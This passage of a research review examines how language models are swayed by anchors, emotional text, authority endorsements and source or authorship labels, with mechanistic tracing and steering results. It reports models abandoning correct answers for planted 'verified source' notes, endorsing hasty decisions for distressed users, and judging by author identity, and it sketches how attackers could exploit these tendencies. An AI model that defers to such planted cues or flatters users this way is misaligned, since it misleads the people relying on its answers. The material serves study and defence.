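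Low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it in all four models. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B, the average moved down by 14% of the range of options and up by 20%. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it moved down by 6% and up by 2%. Instruction training strengthened the effect in Qwen and made little difference overall in Llama. Instruction-trained models therefore didn't show clearly weaker anchoring, although they do show weaker repetition priming.

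The number of options also matters. With nine options, both anchors shifted the instruction-trained Qwen model in the expected directions on 66% of questions, but with two options they did so on only 2%. With two options, the high anchor lowered the average answer by 42% of the range. An attacker who planted a high number next to a choice between two prices could therefore push this model toward the lower price.

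The tracing method builds on activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts, one with the anchor and one without, and record the values the model computes at each internal step. They then copy a value from one run into the other and see how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, the anchor's influence probably passes through that step.

Repeating this for every connection in a model would take a very long time. Attribution patching estimates the result instead, by multiplying how much a value differs between the two runs by how sensitive the answer is to a small change in that value:

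$$\text{estimated effect} \approx (a_{\text{anchor}} - a_{\text{control}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the internal value and $m$ is the score of the correct option minus the score of the anchor option. Owusu and colleagues used a refined version that averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. They then checked the ranking by keeping the top-ranked connections at their control values and giving everything else its value from the anchored run. If the top-ranked connections carry the anchor's influence, $m$ should return to roughly its value without the anchor.

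Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the ranked connections scored 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Ranking whole components instead of the connections between them gave only 0.60 to 0.71, which suggests that no small set of "biased" components causes anchoring. The averages overstate recovery for the smallest circuits. With 5% of connections and a low anchor, recovery was 92% in the base Qwen model but only 41% in the instruction-trained Llama model.

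Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top-ranked connections, and a ranking made with one worked almost as well for the other. An earlier number therefore seems to reach the answer by a common route, whether it pulls the answer up or down. That route runs through the middle and later layers in Qwen, but mostly through earlier layers in Llama. Huang and colleagues had used activation patching on ten questions in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that anchoring is a shallow, early-layer effect, but that result now looks specific to Llama.

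Training can also change the route. When Owusu and colleagues selected 5% of the connections in the base Qwen model using the ranking from its instruction-trained version, recovery fell from 92% to 29%. A developer who disabled the route in one version might have to find it again in the next. The experiment doesn't show whether these connections also carry numbers the model should use. If they do, disabling them would do harm.

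The newest model tested in these anchoring experiments is Qwen3 235B, from 2025, so the size of the effect in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

### Distressing stories, angry scenes and unhappy users

The evidence is considerably weaker for emotional priming than for anchoring. A number usually shifts later estimates towards it, while emotional text has large effects in some experiments, no clear effect in others, and opposite effects in different models.

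The largest effects come from the grocery experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025). Agents running on ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shopped with a budget of $24, $54 or $108, before and after reading traumatic narratives. Across 2,250 runs, the baskets scored lower on the study's health measure after the narratives for all three models and all three budgets, by 0.08 to 0.13 points, or 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations.

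Those standardised effects are very large by the standards of psychology, but each is the change divided by the variation between runs, which may be very small when a model receives the same prompt repeatedly. The before-and-after design holds the model and budget constant, but reading any long text or shopping a second time could also alter the basket. To show that distress caused the change, an experiment also needs agents that read an equally long neutral story. Even then, the model need not have anything like anxiety, because it could have learned to associate stress with comfort food from people who often write about them together.

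In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found that traumatic narratives raised GPT-4's self-reported anxiety. This change in how the model describes itself may not affect its decisions.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 but make money overall. Before playing, the model wrote a short scene meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, and the scene stayed in its context window.

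Emotion had no significant average effect on how well the models played, though an earlier study of people found that a happy mood led to faster gains early in the game. Anger changed some models' early behaviour, but not consistently. In the simplest agent design, it made Qwen2.5 7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier and GPT-oss-20b settle later. With 18 games per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, though probably not one as large as in the grocery study. The models were also much smaller than those in the grocery study.

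Short emotional remarks have even less effect on answers to questions with a right answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, the largest change in accuracy for any of four models was a fall of 1.8 percentage points, while paraphrasing the problems lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. On medical questions, it made little difference whether the user was slightly or extremely upset. The effects were largest on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

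Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion throughout. They take this as evidence that emotional tone carries a usable signal. But they didn't test a program that chose among six neutral sentences, which might have produced similar gains.

Emotion has a clearer effect when it comes from a user asking for advice. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) reports 324 conversations about changing careers, expanding a business or emigrating, in which the user was cold, neutral or distressed. Emotional context significantly increased support for premature decisions in five of six recent commercial models. On a 100-point scale, support rose by 22.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.2 for GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus showed no significant change. This result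 is closer to sycophancy than to priming, because a user's distress is relevant to how an adviser should respond. The mistake is to respond by encouraging a hasty decision more strongly.

### Stories passed from model to model

Emotional content can also affect what a model passes on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) adapted five experiments from research on people and had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3-era technology, retell the material in chains. Like the people in the earlier research, the model favoured social, negative, threatening and stereotype-consistent content.

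This early result comes from a model long since replaced, and it concerns selection rather than judgment. To show that the slant changes a later reader's conclusion, an experiment would need to end the chain with a decision and compare it with one based on the original document.

### Why the human studies are a poor guide

Srull and Wyer's experiment, a founding result in priming research, has replicated poorly. Participants rated the hostility of Donald, a character whose behavior was ambiguous, and priming shifted their ratings by about 3 points on a 10-point scale. When McCarthy and colleagues (2018) combined results from 22 laboratories, the difference was 0.08 points. The effects of money and fishy smells have also been hard to replicate, so there are few dependable social priming effects to look for in models. Anchoring is much better established in people, and the dataset that supplied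 Owusu and colleagues' questions draws on 96 studies.

A prime that fails to replicate in people may still work on a model. A person who unscrambles a sentence and then rates a character named Donald has to carry some trace of the sentence in memory, while a model still has the sentence in its context window. The model may also reproduce the published result if its training data described the original experiment, so a test needs new material as well as a neutral text of the same length.

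## Does a model give up a correct answer when an authority contradicts it?

A source cue tells the model that someone who should know has endorsed a particular answer, whereas an anchoring test only shows it a random number. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) measured how often such a cue makes a model abandon a correct answer.

### A note from "the verified source"

Kumar and Chopra used trivia questions with two possible answers, and the model had to reply in a short sentence. Each question had three versions: one with no added text, one that opened with a note giving the right answer "according to the verified source", and one that opened with the same note giving the wrong answer. Qwen3.5 correctly wrote that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus when there was no note, but answered Saturn after a note endorsing Saturn.

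The table gives the flip rates for all eight models.

| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so it should have about as many lucky guesses as wrong answers. OLMo-3.1 did no better than chance without a note, so many of the correct answers it gave up were probably guesses, and it is reasonable to drop a guess when someone offers information. By the same estimate, lucky guesses make up only about a tenth of the correct answers from GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, far too few to explain their flip rates of 45% and 88%.

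Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly changed its answers, and Kumar and Chopra offer no explanation. They could extract an answer from only 77% of its replies, but that share was the same with and without the note. Gemini's result shows that a capable model doesn't have to behave like the other seven. The flip rates of GPT-5.4's several successors on this test are unknown.

Kumar and Chopra also varied how strongly the note was worded for the five open-weight models, whose internal values researchers can download and inspect. In every model, the hedged wording produced the fewest flips and the "verified" wording the most. Gemma-4 gave wrong answers 10% of the time without a note. A note saying that one source suggested the wrong answer had little effect, raising that share to about 13%. The share was 21% when the note "strongly suggested" the wrong answer and 66% to 67% when it mentioned a verified source.

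These notes differ in how certain they sound and in the source they cite. One example from Qwen3.5 separates these two factors, though it covers only a single question. The model was asked in which century Louis IV and Louis V ruled France. It kept its correct answer when a note flatly stated the wrong century, and changed it only when the note cited a verified source.

### Professors, physicians and first-year students

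*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) kept the wording of the endorsement fixed and changed only the endorser's rank. It used exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with four ranks for each subject. In medicine, the ranks were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. Each person endorsed the right answer in one version of a question and a wrong answer in another.

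Across 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters, endorsements from higher-ranked people generally shifted answers more, whether the endorsements were right or wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA's medical licensing questions. The model scored 54% with no endorsement.

| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
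|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

This model's accuracy is 92% when a physician endorses the right answer and 19% when the physician endorses a wrong one. Oddly, the model becomes less accurate when a first-year student endorses the right answer (the top left figure). Two Gemma models showed the same pattern. The models seem to treat a beginner's endorsement as a reason to choose something else, which looks like a mistake, since even a beginner presumably does better than random guessing.

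A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer also made DeepSeek-R1 more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, and found that it fell by 0.26. With the endorsement, four in five of the model's answers were wrong, so much of the added confidence was probably in errors. A system that asks a person to check only uncertain answers would miss many of these errors. Entropy also fell in most of the other models, but in Qwen3-4B-Thinking it rose on the mathematics questions and on one of the two medical sets.

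Comparisons between endorsers of different ranks are more reliable here than comparisons with the prompt that had no endorsement. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on MedQA rose from 52% to 70% after a first-year student endorsed a *wrong* answer, perhaps because the extra line helped the model adapt to the answer format. Mammen and colleagues also took each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, so even the study's four reasoning models answered without reasoning.

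*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up on the same medical questions, examines the internal workings of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A wrong hint attributed to a physician lowered their accuracy from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%. The hint made no visible difference in the early layers, but the hinted answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. The researchers also trained small classifiers on prompts without a hint to identify the correct letter from a model's internal values. On questions where the hint flipped Gemma's answer, these classifiers were right more than 90% of the time before layer 28 and about 5% of the time after it.

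The paper calls this the erasure of knowledge, which seems too strong. When a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so the classifiers may only have learned to detect the upcoming answer. One of the paper's examples also counts against erasure. When a physician endorsed option C, Gemma correctly wrote that a patient in diabetic ketoacidosis would have low bicarbonate in the urine, then chose option C, which lists high bicarbonate.

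*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reached a different conclusion about rank. Models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and it mattered more whether the opinion was in the first person ("I believe") or the third. The results may be compatible, because these users were describing their own expertise, while Mammen and colleagues presented the physician's rank as a fact about someone else. Joswin and colleagues also point out that the earlier study placed the opinion before the question, not after it.

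Larger commercial models also distinguish between endorsers. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-4 31B and Qwen3 32B difficult multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and let them reply only with a letter. A statement that a subject expert had chosen a wrong option flipped 41.1% of correct answers, compared with 12.5% when "most people" had chosen it. The flip rate for the expert ranged from 17% in GPT-5.4 to 66% in Gemma-4. Claude gave up 37% of its correct answers to the expert but only 1.3% to "another AI assistant".

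When the expert endorsed the right option instead, accuracy across the four models rose from 49% to 85%. A model that ignored experts altogether would lose that benefit.

### When should a model change its mind?

The main objection to treating every flip as a failure is that an authority's opinion is evidence, as were the expert opinions used as anchors.

Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives its own answer probability $p$. A source that is right with probability $r$ endorses the other option. If the model is right, the source has made a mistake, which happens with probability $1-r$. If the model is wrong, the source is right, which happens with probability $r$. Bayes' rule gives the model's new probability for its own answer:

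$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

When a source that is right 80% of the time contradicts a model that is 90% sure of its answer, the probability that the model's answer is correct falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. If the source is right 95% of the time, the probability falls to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, and the model should switch.

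In general, the model should switch exactly when $r$ is greater than $p$. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses this rule as the standard of correctness in a benchmark for training models. The formula assumes that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. If two such sources, each right 80% of the time and independent of each other, both disagreed with the model, its confidence should fall from 90% to 36%. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) finds that several authorities sway models more than one does, and this behavior is therefore not wrong in principle.

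By this standard, a flip rate alone can't show that a model made a mistake. If GPT-5.4 assumes that a verified source is right 99% of the time, it should give up every answer it holds with less than 99% confidence, which might include 45% of its correct answers.

This defence is weak because the model had no sign that anyone had verified anything. Models prefer some named websites and nationalities to others, but "the verified source" has no name, and anyone who can edit a web page can write those words. The relevant $r$ is therefore the share of all such notes, including planted ones, that are right.

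Suppose real verified sources are right 95% of the time, but one note in ten is planted and always names the wrong answer. Then $r$, the chance that a note is right, is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, and a model that was 90% sure of its answer should still keep it after a note contradicts it, with 60% confidence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a report from someone who is truthful 80% of the time can change the odds by a factor of four at most, however conclusive the evidence that person saw.

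A model makes an error if it defers to a bare label from an unknown writer as though it were a proven record, or if it defers equally to sources it has been told differ in reliability. The second error is easier to test for, because an experimenter can tell the model how often each source is right.

Ravikiran and Vohra tested this with sources that were supposedly right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The sources always endorsed a wrong option, and the table shows the resulting flip rates.

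| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Qwen3 gave up about as many correct answers to a source that is usually wrong as to one that is nearly always right, which no level of confidence could justify. Gemma-4 came closest to the Bayesian pattern, although it gave way to the "subject expert" more often than any other model.

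GPT-5.4 looks the most robust, but it may switch too rarely. The rule that a model should switch when $r$ exceeds $p$ also holds for more than two options, if the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the others. GPT-5.4 kept nine in ten of its correct answers against a source said to be right 90% of the time, which would be justified only if it held those answers with at least 90% confidence. Such high confidence seems unlikely on a test where it got only 46% of the questions right. It may instead have discounted the stated figure, which would be reasonable if the figure came from a stranger.

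Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested much smaller models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and let them reason before answering. Each prompt contained a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the answer was X. The researchers sampled up to 500 answers per question to measure how far the hint moved the log-odds of X, which is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ when X has probability $p$. With four options, Bayes' rule says that a source that is right with probability $r$ should move them by:

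$$\Delta = \ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero at $r$ = 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, and negative below it. In Qwen3.5 2B and Gemma-4 E2B, the dog moved the log-odds by 2 or more on average, enough to raise an option from 50% to 88%. By the formula, a shift of 2 would be the right response to a dog that answers 71% of exam questions correctly.

The models adjusted very little for the source's stated accuracy. The shift towards the source's answer should grow by 5.89 in log-odds as stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, but it grew by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved *towards* the answer of a source described as never right. A source described as a malicious actor still moved them by about 0.44, enough to raise an option from 50% to 61%. Both moved away from X when a professor said the answer was not X, so they could respond to a negative hint when the prompt stated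 it explicitly.

In one respect these models did behave like Bayesians. A given source moved the log-odds by about the same amount on average whether the model started out doubtful or fairly confident, as the formula requires, but the size of the shift was wrong. Training may contribute to this error. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a small experimental network for following hints, it learned to follow even a source whose hints contained no information. But they couldn't check whether the same thing had happened in the models they tested.

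In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) found that inserted statements changed an older model's answers less for well-known people and places than for obscure ones. This is also how a model should behave, if it knows more about the familiar ones. Models can also consider a source's track record, though they do so selectively. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), five of six models gave weight to a forecaster's good record when judging claims about hidden natural causes, but almost none when judging claims about spiritual ones.

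Models also misjudge the strength of evidence when no authority is involved. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a particular cancer cell line. The model reads up to 16 related results from published data and estimates the probability that a direct experiment supports the hypothesis.

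GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three quarters of the time, but the probabilities they stated were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%. When the results arrived one at a time, each model's probability rose on average after supporting results, fell after contrary ones and changed little after inconclusive ones. But the changes were too large in every model that Igoe and colleagues had not trained for the task. They were about eight times too large in the worst case, Qwen3 30B answering without reasoning. So the models tested by Guo and colleagues and by Igoe and colleagues often adjust their probabilities in a sensible direction but by the wrong amount. An attacker can exploit this if a weak claim produces a large shift.

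### Finding an authority direction

Kumar and Chopra also investigated how the verified-source note affects the internal computations of the open-weight models. At each layer, a model turns the text so far into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space that tracks some feature of the text is called an activation direction. Researchers can add it to an activation, or remove it, to test what it does.

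To find such a direction, Kumar and Chopra ran hundreds of questions in all three versions and recorded the activations at a chosen layer and token. They averaged these for the neutral, correct-source and wrong-source versions to get $\mu_N$, $\mu_C$ and $\mu_W$. Then they added up the shifts that the two notes had caused and scaled the result to length 1:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{(\mu_C - \mu_N) + (\mu_W - \mu_N)}{\lVert(\mu_C - \mu_N) + (\mu_W - \mu_N)\rVert}$$

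Endorsements of right and wrong answers both contribute to the direction, so it reflects the presence of an endorsement regardless of whether the endorsed answer is correct.

To test whether the direction can cause flips, they added it to the activations for neutral prompts, which contain no note. At the best setting for each model, this flipped 59% of correct answers in OLMo-3.1, 33% in GPT-OSS, 19% in OLMo-2 and 16% in Qwen3.5. A random direction changed the results by no more than 1 or 2 percentage points. They also fitted a direction to a placebo note, which restated a plain fact at the same length. Adding that direction flipped between 0% and 2.9% of correct answers. The extra text and the disturbance to the model therefore explain little of the effect.

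To remove a direction from an activation $h$, they subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

In two dimensions, with $h$ = (3, 4), $\hat{v}$ = (1, 0) and full strength $\alpha$ = 1, removing the component along $\hat{v}$ leaves (0, 4). If following the note depends on the removed component, the model should return to its original answer.

### Is trusting a source the same as agreeing with a user?

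Most work on sycophancy concerns agreement with the user, but in several models the verified source was far more persuasive than the user. In Grok-4.20, the source raised the share of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while a user who claimed to be a domain expert raised it by 1. In GPT-5.4, the source raised it by 35 points and the user lowered it by 3. But in Qwen3.5, the user had 85% of the source's effect. The two cues also differed in wording and position. The user was only "pretty sure" and spoke after the question, while the source's note came before it.

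Kumar and Chopra then fitted one direction to wrong-source prompts and another to wrong-user prompts, and removed each in turn. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often models followed the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
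| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing either direction mainly affected the model's response to the cue that direction was fitted to. The effects were only partly separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

These results are surprising because the source and user directions are nearly parallel. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.995 in GPT-OSS, so removing either direction also removes about 99% of any shift along the other. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the small part the directions don't share accounts for the difference between the cues, but they didn't isolate that part, and the result needs independent replication.

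A further experiment by Kumar and Chopra is more convincing because they fixed the settings in advance and controlled for wording and position. They averaged activations over the words of the cue, took the difference between source and user prompts, and removed whatever the two cues had in common. Pushing activations for source prompts towards the user side lowered agreement with the wrong answer by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo-3.1. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two cues. Pushing activations for user prompts towards the source side raised agreement by about as much.

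Kumar and Chopra found that the standard method of steering models away from sycophancy reduced agreement with the wrong source by only 3 to 17 points. Training a model not to flatter users may therefore leave its tendency to agree with sources mostly intact.

The method failed in Gemma-4. The note flipped 63% of this model's correct answers, but adding the authority direction flipped 10.6% in one run and 1.7% when the researchers repeated it. The direction tracked whether a note was present and how strong it was, but didn't control whether the model followed it. In OLMo-2, removing a control direction associated with the model's ordinary assistant persona reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. The experiment therefore doesn't show which direction matters.

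Joswin and colleagues had less success with averaged directions. Adding the shift caused by a physician's hint on one question to the same question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, but adding the average shift across questions reproduced at most 7%. This may be because their questions had four options. The shift from one question contains information about which letter the physician endorsed, and averaging over different letters cancels out that information. A direction doesn't need to point to a letter if removing it only has to weaken deference. This would be consistent with the results of Mammen and colleagues, who fitted a direction to the difference between expert and beginner writing styles and found that subtracting it brought accuracy back towards the level without a hint.

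### What removing deference would cost

Removing the authority direction helped most in Qwen3.5, which followed the wrong source on 42.7% of trivia questions before removal and 5.2% after it. The rate fell less in GPT-OSS (from 59.9% to 44.0%), OLMo-3.1 (from 83.4% to 64.0%) and OLMo-2 (from 82.8% to 53.3%).

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. On questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-OSS still followed the wrong source after removal 73% of the time in the main run, but only 7% in a check on separate questions. Kumar and Chopra say the two runs are separate, and they did not keep the individual answers from the check.

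They also checked for damage to other abilities, using 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 200 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They detected no loss of accuracy, but with so few questions, the true loss could be as large as 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. OLMo-2 solved only 12% of the mathematics problems to begin with, so its score could not fall much.

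They didn't test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source. The direction comes from both correct and incorrect endorsements, so removing it probably weakens the influence of both.

Yang and Yeung found the same trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5 7B. As they put more weight on accepting reliable sources, the model's acceptance of them rose from 0% to 97%, while its rejection of sources no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. Before this training, it accepted reliable sources 67% of the time and rejected the coin-toss sources 52% of the time. The training examples never depended on how reliable the source was, so the model could only learn to defer more often or less often to all sources.

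Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples that varied both the source's reliability and the strength of the model's own evidence, so that the right choice depended on whether $r$ exceeded $p$. The share of correct decisions rose from 64% to 84%, and the model required a more reliable source when its own evidence was stronger. But it had also learned to trust a source's claims about its own reliability, so an attacker could mislead it by claiming high accuracy. When an independent audit contradicted those claims, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training.

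## Is the same content judged differently when a different source is named?

In the authority experiments, someone vouched for a particular answer. A byline or web address can change how a model rates the accompanying text even without such an endorsement.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, *Science Advances*, November 2025), four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, climate policy and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1. It rated each statement ten times, once with no author named and once for each of nine authors: "a person", a person from each of China, France and the US, an unspecified language model, and each of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings. When the prompt named no author, the models mostly agreed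 with each other's statements, with average ratings above 0.9.

### A Chinese author

All four models rated the statements lower when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". Across all topics, DeepSeek Reasoner, the only Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points out of 100. The drops were larger on international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza). The table shows the change in points from the ratings with no author named. It also shows the much smaller effect of naming a language model as the author.

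| Model | Person from China, international politics | Language model, all topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the named author was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok 2 rated a statement supporting public healthcare 0.95 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system.

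In these cases, the models seem to have rated whether the statement suits its author, although they were prompted to say whether they agreed with it. Germani and Spitale similarly suggest that models treat people as sharing their government's position and judge the statement on that basis. This is consistent with the lack of a visible shift against Chinese authors on environmental policy, and with DeepSeek agreeing slightly more with them on Gaza.

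The study's own term, "anti-Chinese bias", may therefore be too broad. The statements expressed positions the models considered right, so few can have defended Chinese government policy. The models might rate statements that did defend it higher when told the author was Chinese. They would still rate a Chinese dissident's writing lower, which would also harm anyone relying on them to moderate or rank political writing fairly.

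The four models date from late 2024 and early 2025. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The models marked the writing quality of four of Popov's own texts out of 10, and only the file name changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Over 152 repetitions of each combination, Claude and Gemini gave Chen about 0.05 points less than Sergey, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the two names the same. The result doesn't show that the political effect has gone, because one of the texts was about junior chess in Wales, and nobody expects a Chinese author to hold an official view on that.

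Some single texts also shifted by more than the averages. Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for an exam answer and 0.35 less for an excerpt from a popular book. Across all six file names, the largest gap on one text was 0.39 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude. Claude's gap is almost half the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated texts. The direction is hard to predict, so someone who wanted a better mark would have to try several names on the same model, and the result might not hold on another system. In a small check on one text, a file name crediting Claude raised Claude's mark by 0.69 points in the main setup but lowered it by 0.28 when Claude opened the text as an uploaded file.

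### Written by a person or by a machine

To compare models with people, Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version in each style. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

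| Authorship labels | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Swapping both labels at once changed the models' choices by 34 points and people's by 14. Compared with no labels, the models' choices shifted by 15 to 20 points and people's by 6 to 8.

Naming Queneau in the human label can't be the main explanation, because the models behaved much the same when the labels were simply "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". His name is still a fair reason to expect a good match, since he invented the exercise.

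The effect is much smaller when models rate texts than when they choose between them. In a second experiment by Popov, on 90 texts written by language models, all three current models rated a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower out of 10 when the file name credited an AI than when it credited a person. With Popov's own human-written texts, Claude rated the AI-labelled versions slightly higher. The tasks and models differ from those of Haverals and Martin, but forced choice probably explains part of their larger effect, because a slight preference can decide between two passages that are about equally good.

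Models also judge work differently when told it is their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this without the influence of writing style in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated such selections on a seven-point scale. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten models showed this difference. Without labels, and after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found no general preference for a model's own work.

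Authorship labels can also affect which documents a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told three models who had written the source documents for their answers. This changed the quality of the models' citations by 3% to 18%, and the models could favour documents labelled as human-written.

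*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier findings that dense retrievers, search programs that compare texts by their numerical representations, favoured unlabelled AI-written passages over human ones with the same meaning. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference of this kind in a language model that judged relevance. So a publisher of AI-written pages has little to gain from disclosing that AI wrote them. EU law has required machine-readable marks on AI output since 2026, and the mark could lower a text's score if the judging model can read it.

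### Outlets, journals and shops

Models have learned far more about the *New York Times* or Amazon than about an unnamed source such as "a person". *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term latent source preference for a model's tendency to favour information from some named sources over others. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers with the same meaning but different source names, and asked which was better. Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences mostly ranked the sources similarly.

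The preferred source depended on the subject. Models picked a paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics, but 19% for computer vision. They picked the electronics retailer BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. These choices appear to reflect what each source specializes in, which is what a user would want.

Some of this preference is reasonable, given how the question was worded. For news, Khan and colleagues asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. It is hard to tell from a short text whether a reporter checked the facts, and the outlet's record is evidence of whether they did.

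The same models treated other evidence about sources less sensibly. They often attached different prestige to an outlet depending on whether its age was given in years or as the year it was established. Some favoured sources with fewer followers, and others those with more.

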